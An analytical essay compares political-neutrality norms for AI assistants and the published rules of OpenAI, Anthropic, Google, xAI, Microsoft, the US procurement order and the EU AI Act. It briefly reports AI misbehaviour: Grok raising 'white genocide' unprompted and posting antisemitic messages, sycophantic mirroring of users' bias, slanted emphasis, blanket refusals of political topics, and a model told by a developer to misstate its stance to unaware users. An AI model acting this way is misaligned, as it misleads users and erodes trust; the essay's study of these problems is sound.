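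But an assistant can follow this norm and still slant its answers through its choice of facts. The norm also needs an exception for correcting factual errors, or the assistant would have to leave a false figure in a user's draft. And it doesn't cover what the assistant should do when the user asks for an opinion, which is when she is probably paying the most attention.

### Even-handed help

Even-handedness means answering requests from opposing sides with equal quality, depth and willingness. To test it, reviewers write pairs of requests that differ only in the side they favour, such as a speech for a bond measure and a speech against it, and compare the responses. Anthropic promoted a 94% score on its own test of this kind while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke" AI, according to *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating* (Roytburg,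 2025).

The great advantage of this norm is that nobody has to decide which side is right. It also lets an assistant do useful partisan work. However, reviewers have to decide what should be equal. Patten points out that a philanthropist can give two projects the same amount of money, or give each the amount that would make them equally successful. Similarly, an assistant writing speeches for two sides can give them equal care or make them equally persuasive. If one side has better arguments, making the speeches equally persuasive would require the assistant to weaken those arguments, so equal care is the better definition.

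Even-handedness works badly when two opposing requests differ in how well the evidence supports them. Helping equally well with requests to explain why vaccines cause autism and why they do not would spread a falsehood. An assistant could also pass a test of even-handedness by misleading both sides equally. The test also compares answers given to different people, so if the bookkeeper asks only for the case in favour of the bond, she never sees the equally good case against it that her neighbour received.

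An assistant could help both sides of a debate equally well and still give each side only the same few familiar arguments. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared human-written and model-written essays for 195 debates from the New York Times. It found that 65.3% of people's main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of models' main arguments. This narrowness would probably do the most harm where a side's case depends on an unusual argument.

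### Accounts that each side would accept

The ideological Turing test sets a standard for describing opposing views. It adapts the original Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass as human. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological version in a 2011 Econlib post, after Paul Krugman had argued that liberals can explain conservative views but conservatives cannot explain liberal ones. Caplan suggested putting Krugman in a chat room with five libertarians and having libertarian readers guess who was pretending. Caplan would take the same test among liberals. He wanted to compare people with similar expertise, since an economist's failure to explain a philosopher's position proves little.

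Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) turned the idea into a measurement in *The Ideological Turing Test*, a study with 1,200 British participants. Six hundred gave three reasons for their own position on veganism, Covid-19 vaccines or Brexit, and three for the opposite position. People who held that opposite position then rated how much they agreed with the reasons written for it. A writer passed if the raters agreed with these reasons at least as much as with reasons from people on the raters' own side. Brand and colleagues found high levels of mutual understanding on all three topics. Participants who passed were also less likely to consider their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational.

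*Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, from Experimental History, describes an American study in which 746 paid readers tried to tell real statements by party supporters from fake ones. Members of both parties could write convincing fakes, so an assistant should do at least as well as an ordinary political opponent. As a norm, the test would require the assistant to describe each major position so that the people who hold it, without knowing who wrote the description, accept it as readily as one written by their own side.

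This protects the user from a caricature of views she has never heard firsthand. The norm resembles Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, which aims for text that all the main parties to a dispute can accept as an accurate account of their views. Stray finds a similar attitude among professional mediators, some of whom call themselves "multi-partial", meaning they support everyone equally. In his view, equal representation reflects the equal dignity of the people who hold opinions and does not imply that the opinions are equally good.

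Models may fail this test because of the kinds of argument they use. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark based on public comments on proposed US regulations, found that 60.3% of claims by OpenAI's GPT-5 mini were procedural, compared with 15.7% of claims by people. Normative arguments, which appeal to what is right or wrong, made up 26.6% of human claims and 4.5% of the model's, while arguments from personal experience made up 5.8% and 0.8%. Someone who opposes abortion because they believe it kills a child would hardly recognise their view in an account of regulatory burdens.

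Someone also has to decide which positions to include. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) suggests choosing them by how many people hold them. If an answer has room for k positions, any sufficiently like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population is guaranteed representation. With three positions, that means at least a third of the population. A position held by only 10% of voters would be guaranteed representation only if the answer covered at least ten positions, which is more than most people would read. The method also doesn't exclude false beliefs, so an account of a popular conspiracy theory could satisfy its believers and leave everyone else misinformed.

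### Accuracy first, and who judges it

An accuracy-first norm requires the assistant to state what the evidence supports and how strongly. The assistant presents competing views as balanced only where the evidence is seriously disputed or people disagree about values. Reviewers can compare its factual claims with official statistics or surveys of expert opinion, and check that it has not taken sides on questions of value.

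The main argument for this norm is that balance can mislead. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* describes an experiment by the psychologist Derek Koehler in which all participants saw how many experts took each side of an issue, and some also read comments from one expert on each side. Where the experts largely agreed, those who read the comments were about one-third less likely to believe there was a consensus. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021) reports a similar effect for climate science.

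Some news organisations, such as the BBC, add a statement of where most experts stand (University of Waterloo, *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think*). An experiment on science news, *The influence of weight of evidence strategies*, found that such statements can reduce the false impression of uncertainty. Koehler's result suggests that some of that impression will remain, since his participants had it even when they were given exact counts. For a question with a settled answer, an assistant should probably state the answer first and describe the dissent only if the user wants to know about it.

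Critics of the norm reply that someone has to decide what is accurate. Experts can be wrong, parties disagree about which experts to trust, and a developer that settles such questions for millions of users has a great deal of power. Stray adds that carefully selected true statements can mislead. Stray and colleagues also argue that most controversial questions involve values, including values about which sources to believe. The norm would do the most damage if an assistant told everyone that a disputed claim was settled, such as a precise figure for how many jobs a higher minimum wage would destroy, because any error would then mislead all users in the same direction.

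However, every norm needs a judge. Abstaining requires someone to decide what counts as political, even-handedness requires deciding which requests mirror each other, and the ideological Turing test requires choosing the sides. The need for a judge is therefore a reason to make judgements about accuracy open to challenge, not to give up on accuracy. For the hospital bond, the assistant could name the county office that estimated the tax increase and say what the estimate assumes.

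Some moral questions also have widely accepted answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) argues that a system can answer firmly where there is strong evidence or a broadly accepted moral norm, whereas almost any clear position on a contested issue can look partisan. Models have differed in where they draw this line. Fisher and colleagues asked older models about statements from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the researchers thought needed no balancing. GPT-4o answered 64.6% of the questions directly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints on 68.8% of them. An accuracy-first norm should therefore specify whether basic rights count as settled, or models will interpret it differently.

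### Neutrality as users perceive it

A developer can ask people on each side whether they approve of an answer, instead of relying on a reviewer's judgement. Stray and colleagues define the neutral answer as the one with "maximum equal approval". Let s₁ and s₂ be an answer's average approval from the two sides, from 0 to 1. The developer first discards any answer if another has higher approval from one side and at least equal approval from the other. Of the remaining answers, the neutral one has the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|.

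The researchers tested this definition on 20 American policy issues with 7,434 participants. They took questions from Reddit and collected answers from five models. They also had GPT-5.4 write answers for each side and a balanced answer. The balanced answer gave each side one short paragraph and ended with a sentence acknowledging reasonable disagreement. Each participant stated their position on four issues and rated one answer on each. The table shows average approval for some of the answers.

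| Answer | More conservative side | More liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, balanced answer | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok's ordinary answers were about as evenly approved as the balanced ones, but both sides liked them less, which is why the definition includes high approval as well as equal approval. The balanced answer was the neutral one on 60% of the issues. Each side's approval was only about 0.06 lower for the balanced answer than for an answer that took its own side.

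On some issues, balance reduced approval by more than the average. It reduced approval by 26% on the conservative side for abortion, and by 14% on the liberal side for moving money from the police to social services. The balanced answers gave each side a paragraph, so the researchers attribute these losses to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because they thought the issue did not have two sides.

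Stray and colleagues argue that the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of people who disagree with each other, and that one source everyone trusts is better than separate sources for rival groups. Their method does not assume that every dispute is between left and right. Opinions on labour unions and the death penalty, for example, did not closely follow the main divide between liberals and conservatives.

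However, people can approve of false answers. The researchers expect each side to object to the other's misleading arguments, which would push answers towards the facts, but they tested only questions of value. Even if they are right, neither side would object to a false belief that both share. People with strong views also tend to see fair coverage as biased against them. If one side rates every answer more harshly, equalising approval pulls the answers towards that side. Approval is therefore more useful as a warning sign than as the only goal.

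Critics of formal equality say that treating unequal groups alike preserves the stronger group's advantage, and the same objection could also be made against equal approval. Stray and colleagues reply that a small group's approval counts as much as a large group's, and that people often disagree about which side is the powerful one. The first reply is persuasive for minorities that the method recognises as a side, but it doesn't address groups too small to qualify.

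### The user's own values, and openly partisan assistants

Under a norm of faithful service, the assistant helps each user apply values she has stated or confirmed, so different users may get different answers. It gives the answer she would still endorse after seeing the relevant facts and objections. The liberal voter who asked Claude how to keep a Republican out of the top two places in Los Angeles wanted this kind of help. To test the norm, researchers could record users' priorities, show them the strongest objections to the assistant's advice, and ask whether they still agree with it.

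Faithful service respects the user's right to decide what matters and does not impose the developer's politics on her, but it can easily turn into sycophancy. In Fisher and colleagues' version, called reflective neutrality, the assistant mirrors the user's bias, and they acknowledge that this may reinforce it. An assistant can serve a user's values without repeating her conclusions. A voter who wants low taxes might still support the hospital bond if delaying repairs would cost the county more later, and a faithful adviser would tell her so.

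Memory makes this norm harder to keep. An assistant that remembers the bookkeeper's address, church and clients could infer her politics from them and be wrong. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* notes that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's main public statement on political answers explains how to treat a user whose political identity the system has inferred. A faithful assistant should ask about her priorities instead of guessing them.

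Another possibility is to let people choose between openly partisan assistants. Each would carry a public label stating its leaning and give answers that match it. Users would be free to switch, and the market would have to include the main political positions. Reviewers would check the labels and the range of products, not the neutrality of any single answer. Fisher and colleagues compare the idea to a free press in which individual newspapers are biased but readers can consult several. They propose a "political nutrition label" that would show a system's leanings on different kinds of issue and where they might come from. The political scientist Andrew Hall told Stanford GSB that a choice of models would lower the stakes, because no company would seem to dictate values to everyone, but he also worried that people would hear only what they already believe.

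Labels do not fully protect users. Most of the persuasive effect remained when DiGiuseppe and Robison tested a bias warning. Competition between assistants with different slants would not balance them out if one had far more users than its rivals. Switching assistants is also harder than changing newspapers if the old one holds two years of someone's work and conversations. Open partisanship is reasonable in a product that people choose for its politics, but it is a poor justification for a slant in an assistant used for tasks such as bookkeeping.

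### Duties from human roles

Societies have already written neutrality rules for people in positions of trust. Some of these rules are better suited than others to a private assistant with a memory.

**Civil servants** in Britain must serve governments of any party equally well, and an assistant should do the same for users of any party. Civil servants also may not do party political work, but that restriction makes less sense for an assistant. It exists partly because officials work for the public at public expense, whereas a candidate's volunteer who asks an assistant for help with a leaflet is using her own tool.

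**Judges** take sides, but only after hearing both parties, and they usually give reasons that a higher court can review. They generally may not discuss a case privately with one party. An assistant normally hears from one person in private, so it lacks the procedure that makes a judge's ruling legitimate, but it can still give reasons when it takes a side.

**Teachers** are a closer comparison because their pupils depend on them for knowledge. German civic education follows the Beutelsbach Consensus of 1976, which forbids teachers to overwhelm pupils with an opinion. It also requires them to present as controversial whatever is controversial in scholarship and politics, and to help pupils work out their own interests. All three duties suit an assistant that people rely on for explanations. But most users are adults who chose to use the assistant, so there is less reason to withhold an opinion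 when they ask for one.

**Public broadcasters** have duties of balance because they reach so many people. British rules require "due" impartiality, which means impartiality appropriate to the subject, not equal time for every view. This duty also suits an assistant with millions of users, but an assistant can't meet it in the usual way. A broadcaster can balance one programme with another, and the audience can hear both and complain, whereas an assistant's balance has to appear within the user's own conversations. A strict duty may also discourage coverage. From 1949, the US Fairness Doctrine required licensed stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views, and many people believe that it led stations to avoid controversy, according to Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*. A demanding rule on balance could similarly push developers towards refusals.

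**Fiduciary advisers**, such as lawyers and some financial advisers, must put the client's interests first, keep her secrets and disclose conflicts of interest. These duties are best suited to governing how an assistant uses what it remembers about its user. An assistant that learned about the bookkeeper's debts while helping with her budget should not use them to make a political argument more persuasive. If she asks about a ballot measure on data centres, the assistant should tell her if its developer would gain or lose from it. But a fiduciary has no duty to the people on the other side of a vote, so loyalty to the user cannot replace the broadcaster's duty to the public.

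### Three requests compared

The table applies each norm to a settled empirical question, a dispute about values and a partisan task.

| Norm | "Are humans the main cause of recent global warming?" | "Should abortion be legal?" | "Write a speech for my party's candidate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining | Declines, if the topic list covers climate | Declines | Declines for every party |
| No unrequested opinions | Says yes, without comment on climate policy | May give an opinion, because the user asked | Writes it, without comment on the candidate |
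| Even-handedness | Gives believers and doubters equally careful answers | Gives equal help to someone who wants the case for either side | Would write an equally good speech for the rival |
| Ideological Turing test | Explains doubters' reasons in terms they would accept | Presents each side's moral case as its holders would | Makes the case as real supporters would, and describes opponents' views fairly |
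| Accuracy first | Says yes, and explains how strong the evidence is | Gives the legal and medical facts, and leaves the moral question open | Writes it, but without false claims |
| Perceived neutrality | Uses the wording with the highest equal approval, which may understate the evidence | Gives a short paragraph to each side | Has no good answer, since the other side will dislike any effective speech |
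| Faithful service | Says yes, and relates it to what the user cares about | Helps the user reason from her own moral beliefs | Writes it in her voice, with her reasons |
| Openly partisan assistants | May emphasise or play down the evidence, according to the label | Argues from the declared viewpoint | Writes it willingly for its own side, and may refuse the other |

No norm works well in all three columns. Accuracy first is best for the climate question but does little to settle how to present the moral arguments about abortion. The ideological Turing test provides that guidance. Even-handedness is most useful for the speech, where the user has openly asked for one side and a balanced text would be a failure. An assistant therefore has to recognise the kind of request before it can apply the right norm.

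### Which norm should give way

The hardest choice is between accuracy and perceived neutrality. A serious argument for putting trust first is that an accurate source corrects few mistakes among the half of the electorate that refuses to consult it. Suppose 100 people doubt a well-established finding. A blunt answer keeps 50 of them reading and convinces 30% of those, or 15 people. A gentler answer keeps 90 reading and convinces 20%, or 18 people. The gentler answer leaves more people with an accurate view, provided that it is equally true. If it keeps readers by implying that experts are divided, it misleads all 90. An assistant can therefore adjust its tone to gain trust, but not how strong it says the evidence is.

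Accuracy should come before equal treatment. If equal treatment came first, an assistant could refuse false claims only if it refused the same number from each side, even when one side made more of them. Putting equal treatment first still appeals to governments and regulators, who should be wary of deciding which political claims are true. A developer that puts accuracy first should be able to show that it applies the same standard of evidence to both sides.

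The case for putting the user first is that the assistant works for her and she will cast the vote. If she asks for the best arguments in favour of the bond, an unrequested list of objections may feel like a lecture. The assistant can give her the speech or the arguments she asked for, as long as it makes no false claims. If she asks what the bond would do, she has not chosen a side, and the assistant would be choosing one for her if it tailored its answer to her presumed politics.

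For a general-purpose assistant, the most defensible order of norms puts accuracy first and a ban on unrequested opinions second. The next norm depends on the request: even-handedness for partisan tasks, the ideological Turing test for explanations of disputed values, and faithful service when users want help applying their own values. Developers can use users' approval to detect problems with any of these norms. Abstaining is best reserved for the few requests where any answer would do harm. A developer that sells an openly partisan assistant could drop the ban on unrequested opinions but should still require accuracy.

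This order still leaves room for judgement about which facts to include. An accurate answer could mention both the overruns on other counties' hospital bonds and the nurses' union's role, or neither. The ideological Turing test gives better guidance, because opponents would consider an account incomplete without the overruns, and supporters would consider it incomplete without the shortage of beds. An answer that covers both concerns, with the size of the overruns and the number of new beds, still has to put one first. The assistant could choose which at random for each user, so that any advantage from going first doesn't always go to the same side.

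## Writing the norm down

Developers write their norms into public documents that describe how a model should behave, and governments write theirs into contracts and laws. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, find that developers around the world now publish such documents, but that there is little independent guidance on how to write them. Four questions help to compare the rules now in force:

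1. **Is the rule a default or a firm limit?** A default applies until someone with permission changes it.
2. **May a business that deploys the model change it?** Many people use a model through another company's app. That company writes a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message.
3. **Does it cover omission and emphasis?** An answer about the hospital bond can be slanted even if every sentence in it is true.
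4. **Could an outsider tell when the model breaks it?** A rule about intentions is harder to check than a rule about what an answer contains.

### How OpenAI's rules developed

OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec* goes through the spec's defaults in detail, which included taking an objective point of view and not trying to change anyone's mind. The latter conflicts with accuracy, because correct facts can change minds.

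The February 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Model Spec* separated fixed rules from defaults that users and developers could override. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the revision made objectivity one of the defaults and added a rule against the targeted manipulation of political views. That rule restricts people who want to use the model to manipulate others, so it does little about slant in the model's own answers. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI also gave up copyright in the text and promised to publish new versions on the code-sharing site GitHub, where anyone can compare the wording.

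The 27 October text of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains two main rules on political answers. The first forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. OpenAI lists selective emphasis, the omission of viewpoints and the refusal to discuss controversial topics as forms of steering. The second tells the assistant to take an objective point of view by default, which means different things for different questions:

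- On factual questions, it should emphasise the positions with the strongest evidence.
- On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should give relevant context without taking a stance.
- On fundamental human rights violations, such as slavery, it should say plainly that they are wrong.
- On topics with several perspectives, it should give the strongest arguments for each position, with attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how well the evidence supports it.

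The last instruction is ambiguous when acceptance and evidence conflict, because it doesn't rank them. If 60% of voters believe the bond would double their property tax, but the county estimates a far smaller increase, allocating space by acceptance would give the false belief most of it. The accuracy-first norm would resolve this by ranking evidence above acceptance.

The assistant should still generally argue for any position if a user asks. OpenAI's example is a case for limiting city buildings to three storeys. Under a separate guideline, the assistant should never avoid a topic just because it is controversial, because OpenAI thinks refusing favours the status quo. In the same month, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) set the goal that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction.

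### OpenAI's rules since October 2026

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec twice in 2026. The August revision clarified how the assistant should handle false or unsupported premises, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). This matters for politics because many questions contain a disputed claim, as when a user asks why a mayor "wasted" money on a hospital.

The 29 October 2026 version reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases.

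#### Contested topics

Objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but that the model should not infer a preference for one from what it thinks people want to hear. The bookkeeper should get the best case for the hospital bond if she asks for it, but if she only asks what the bond would do, the answer should not change because two years of her messages sound liberal.

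#### Human agency

OpenAI wants GPT to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency. GPT may point out consequences that a user has overlooked, but it may not treat its prediction of her choice as a choice she has made. For example, it could tell the bookkeeper that other counties' hospital bonds ran over budget, but it could not assume that she will vote no because she dislikes debt and then research only the case against the bond.

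This rule limits paternalism better than it limits slant, because the model still selects which overlooked consequences to mention. An assistant that mentioned only drawbacks would still seem to be helping the user reflect each time.

#### Memories

A new section of OpenAI's Model Spec covers the use of earlier conversations, files and search results. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the August and October texts, describes the section's main requirements. GPT should use context when it is relevant, keep that use proportionate, and respect privacy and the user's control. It should carry over users' stated preferences, but distinguish what users said from what it inferred. It must not make unsupported claims about what the system has stored, deleted or forgotten.

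In OpenAI's example, a user who once asked GPT not to let him order sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. Ordering it at once would ignore his earlier request, and refusing outright would give that request too much weight. GPT should ask whether he wants to make an exception or wait. By analogy, if the bookkeeper once said that she wants lower taxes, the assistant could ask whether she would like to judge the bond by that standard.

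The new text partly fills the gap on inferred political identity that an earlier audit paper found. The Model Spec's opening commitments add some protection, since under them personalisation in ChatGPT should never override a principle above the lowest level of authority, and objectivity is above that level. Mowshowitz found these commitments unchanged in October 2026.

#### Who may override the rules

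The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override "root" rules in a conversation, and only OpenAI can change "system" rules, for example to suit a user's age. Developers, meaning businesses that build on OpenAI's models, can change the defaults below that, and users can change whatever developers have left open. Changing a "user" default such as objectivity requires an explicit instruction, whereas context alone can override a "guideline". OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that an explicit request keeps a change of factual stance visible.

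However, only the person who makes the request can see it. In the October 2025 text, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, OpenAI's sample answer is a flat no, with reasons. The company acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. Its usage policies forbid some kinds of deception, but the model itself should comply.

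ChatGPT users have more protection. OpenAI forbids third parties who customise ChatGPT from introducing biases or omissions that undermine people's ability to form informed opinions. It has also promised never to intentionally compromise objectivity through its own system messages in ChatGPT. It encourages other businesses to follow the same principles in their own products but does not require them to. A hospital builder offering a budgeting app based on GPT could therefore tell the model to favour the bond, and the bookkeeper would have less protection there than in ChatGPT.

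OpenAI states that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, as *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) also reports. A slanted answer may therefore mean that training has fallen short of the rule or that a developer has changed the default, and the user cannot tell which from the answer alone.

### Anthropic's three layers

Anthropic divides its rules among a constitution used in training, a system prompt for its own products, and public statements. The constitution, *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, is the final authority on how the company wants Claude to behave. It covers general-access models, and Anthropic says some specialised models do not fully fit it. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on rules of action.

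The constitution says people across the political spectrum should see Claude as fair. By default, Claude should give balanced information, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and not volunteer political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public don't. It should make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Businesses may generally change these defaults, within limits that protect users from harmful deception and manipulation.

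The passages on honesty cover omission in more detail. Anthropic counts selective emphasis and misleading but true statements as forms of deception. It also cites the number of people Claude talks with as a reason for Claude not to nudge them towards its own views. But the ban on deception applies to attempts to create a false impression. A model that had learned a habit of opening with costs could break the balance rule without trying to deceive anyone.

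The system prompt adds more specific instructions. In versions published in late 2025, Anthropic told Claude to treat a request for persuasive text as a request for the best case the position's defenders would make. Claude was also told to end with opposing perspectives or empirical disputes, even when it agreed with the position. Outsiders can easily check for that ending, but it may annoy a campaign volunteer who wanted only a speech. Businesses that use Claude through Anthropic's developer platform write their own system prompts.

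Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) sets a standard of equal depth, engagement and analytical rigour for different political viewpoints. The company rewards its model for meeting this standard during training and repeats instructions on neutrality in every conversation on Claude.ai. A long defence of one position and a single sentence for its opposite would violate the standard, so outsiders can detect gross breaches by comparing answers. Answers of equal depth could still be slanted, for example if they always mentioned the tax bill first.

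According to the same statement, customers may not use Claude for deceptive political campaigns, fake content meant to influence political discourse, voter fraud, or misleading information about how to vote. It does not list openly partisan assistants among the prohibited uses. Anthropic has also asked three outside organisations, including the Foundation for American Innovation and the Collective Intelligence Project, to help review how its models handle political conversations and other questions of free expression.

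### Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Under Google's public guidelines, the Gemini app should follow users' instructions without expressing opinions or beliefs, unless a user tells it to. This default covers stated opinions but leaves emphasis largely to judgement. In 2024 Google also restricted Gemini's answers to questions about elections, which is closer to abstaining.

Meta appears to have published no comparable rulebook for its assistant. When it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said it wanted them to explain both sides of contentious issues and refuse fewer political questions. Outsiders can quote these goals, but the announcement doesn't define what would count as a breach.

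xAI relies mainly on system prompts for Grok. It began to publish them in May 2025, after an unauthorised change had led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In July it added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It removed the line within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages. A later prompt allowed Grok to ignore users who tried to force a partisan answer to a subjective political question, whereas OpenAI would generally let the user choose. Publication lets outsiders see what xAI tells the model, but xAI can rewrite a prompt overnight, and a prompt reveals nothing about slant learned in training.

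Microsoft published an AI code of conduct in September 2026. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) describes it as a draft that the company had not yet used in training. The code's reported priorities are human control and acceptance of shutdown, which do not determine how an assistant should describe a ballot measure.

### The US procurement order

On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally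 encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

The order binds agencies directly and suppliers through their contracts. It does not regulate the assistant the bookkeeper uses at home. If a supplier breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier the cost of removing the model. The order makes exceptions for national security systems where appropriate.

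The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, issued guidance in December 2025 as memorandum M-26-04, which gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Agencies must normally obtain from a supplier an acceptable use policy, documentation on the model or system, resources for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. For some purchases they may ask for more, such as details of system prompts or the results of bias tests. The order directs OMB to let suppliers comply through disclosure and to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable.

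Compliance therefore depends heavily on documents. An agency can check that a supplier has disclosed its system prompt, but it may not be able to tell from the files that the model routinely describes one party's policies by their costs and the other's by their benefits. The word "intentionally" narrows the neutrality rule further, because a developer can release a slanted model without meaning to. Officials who use the model can report bad answers, but people outside government usually don't see the answers or the full contract file.

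#### Whether the demand is itself political pressure

Critics object that a government that demands neutrality also gets to define it. The order supports their case, because its only named example of ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, a set of ideas associated with the president's opponents. Without a conservative counterpart, the order is not even-handed by the test of paired requests.

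Officials have also pressured developers over products that the government was not buying. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had reportedly ranked Trump poorly among recent presidents on antisemitism. A developer that receives such a demand may find it easier to soften its answers about the officials who can investigate it. The US Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a state may not interfere with private speech to impose its own idea of ideological balance.

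Defenders of the order reply that the government is acting as a customer. Officials already have to serve people of every party, and an agency may reasonably refuse to buy a tool that would make this harder. The order says the federal government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private marketplace, and it lets suppliers comply through disclosure. A supplier could also give agencies a separate system prompt and leave its consumer product unchanged.

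The reply justifies requiring accuracy and disclosure in tools that officials use, but not singling out one side's ideas. Separate prompts only partly remove the pressure on consumer products, because developers usually train one underlying model for everyone. A better clause would forbid undisclosed partisan judgements of any kind, name no ideology, and let reviewers from several political camps see the evidence. The government would still choose what to buy, but which opinions count as bias would not depend on who is president.

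### What EU law requires

The European Union has no general rule that an assistant must be politically neutral. Its AI Act addresses political influence by banning harmful manipulation, setting duties for the most capable models, and applying special rules to systems intended to influence votes.

The ban applies to every AI system, including assistants built on general-purpose models. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. No business can opt out, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But a regulator would struggle to apply the ban to an assistant that mentions a tax bill before new hospital beds, because the regulator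 would have to show both a prohibited technique and significant harm, and each answer might move its reader only slightly.

The Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce serious risks to society, and it presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations fall into this category. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 offers one way to show compliance. Signatories must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, which the code defines to include persuasion or personalised targeting that strategically distorts the beliefs of large populations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

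Signatories send the European Commission a description of their safety process and a report on each model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties concern risk management, so a company could meet them and still release an assistant with a small slant. Outsiders would struggle to find out, because the code does not require companies to publish the reports in full.

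The Act also classes systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk, which brings duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. This category covers a chatbot that a party builds to win votes, but it doesn't obviously cover a general assistant that explains ballots. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties to as late as December 2027. Separate EU rules on political advertising, which require labels and limit targeting, could apply if a campaign paid to appear in an assistant's answers.

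### The rules compared

| Rule | Default or firm limit? | May a deploying business change it? | Does it cover omission and emphasis? | Could an outsider detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, objective point of view | Default that yields only to an explicit request | Yes, but not to bias ChatGPT | Yes, through proportionate attention | Partly, by comparing answers |
| OpenAI, no agenda of the model's own | Worded as a firm limit | It can impose its own viewpoint instead | Yes, by name | Rarely, because an agenda is an intention |
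| Anthropic, balance and equal depth | Default | Generally yes | Depth, but not the order of facts | Yes, for large differences |
| Google, no opinions unless told | Default | The guidelines cover only Google's app | Barely | Yes, for stated opinions |
| xAI, Grok's system prompts | Instructions that xAI can rewrite | They cover only xAI's products | Barely | The instructions are public, but their effects need testing |
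| US procurement order | Condition of a federal contract | Only if users can readily see the judgement | Not by name | Mainly the agency and its staff |
| EU ban on manipulation | Firm limit | No | Only as part of a harmful technique | Mainly regulators |
| EU duties on systemic risk | Firm duty to assess and reduce risk | The duty stays with the model's provider | Not by name | Mainly the Commission |

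The firmest rules are the least useful against a small slant, because lawmakers reserve them for serious harm. The developers' defaults deal with ordinary answers, but a business can usually change them without telling the user. A clause for ballot questions could avoid both problems:

> When a user asks what a ballot measure would do, the assistant states the measure's main effects, says how large they are, and cites its sources. It includes the leading argument from each side in the official voter pamphlet and corrects any false claim in them. It does this regardless of what it knows or infers about the user's politics. A business may have the assistant decline such questions, but may not make it favour a side without telling the user in the same conversation.

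Users can override this norm by asking for one side, but the business cannot. The norm covers omission because a reviewer can check answers against the pamphlet's list, which the developer did not write. Given 100 answers, the reviewer can count how many leave out the new beds or the tax bill.

Covering emphasis takes one more sentence, which would require the assistant to choose at random which side's argument comes first. Each side's argument should then come first in about 50 of the 100 answers. A 65 to 35 split would be three standard deviations from even and would justify an investigation. The clause works less well where no official pamphlet exists, as with most questions about national policy. In those cases, the developer would need another outside list of the main arguments, perhaps one approved by people from each side.

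## Applying the norm when a user asks how to vote

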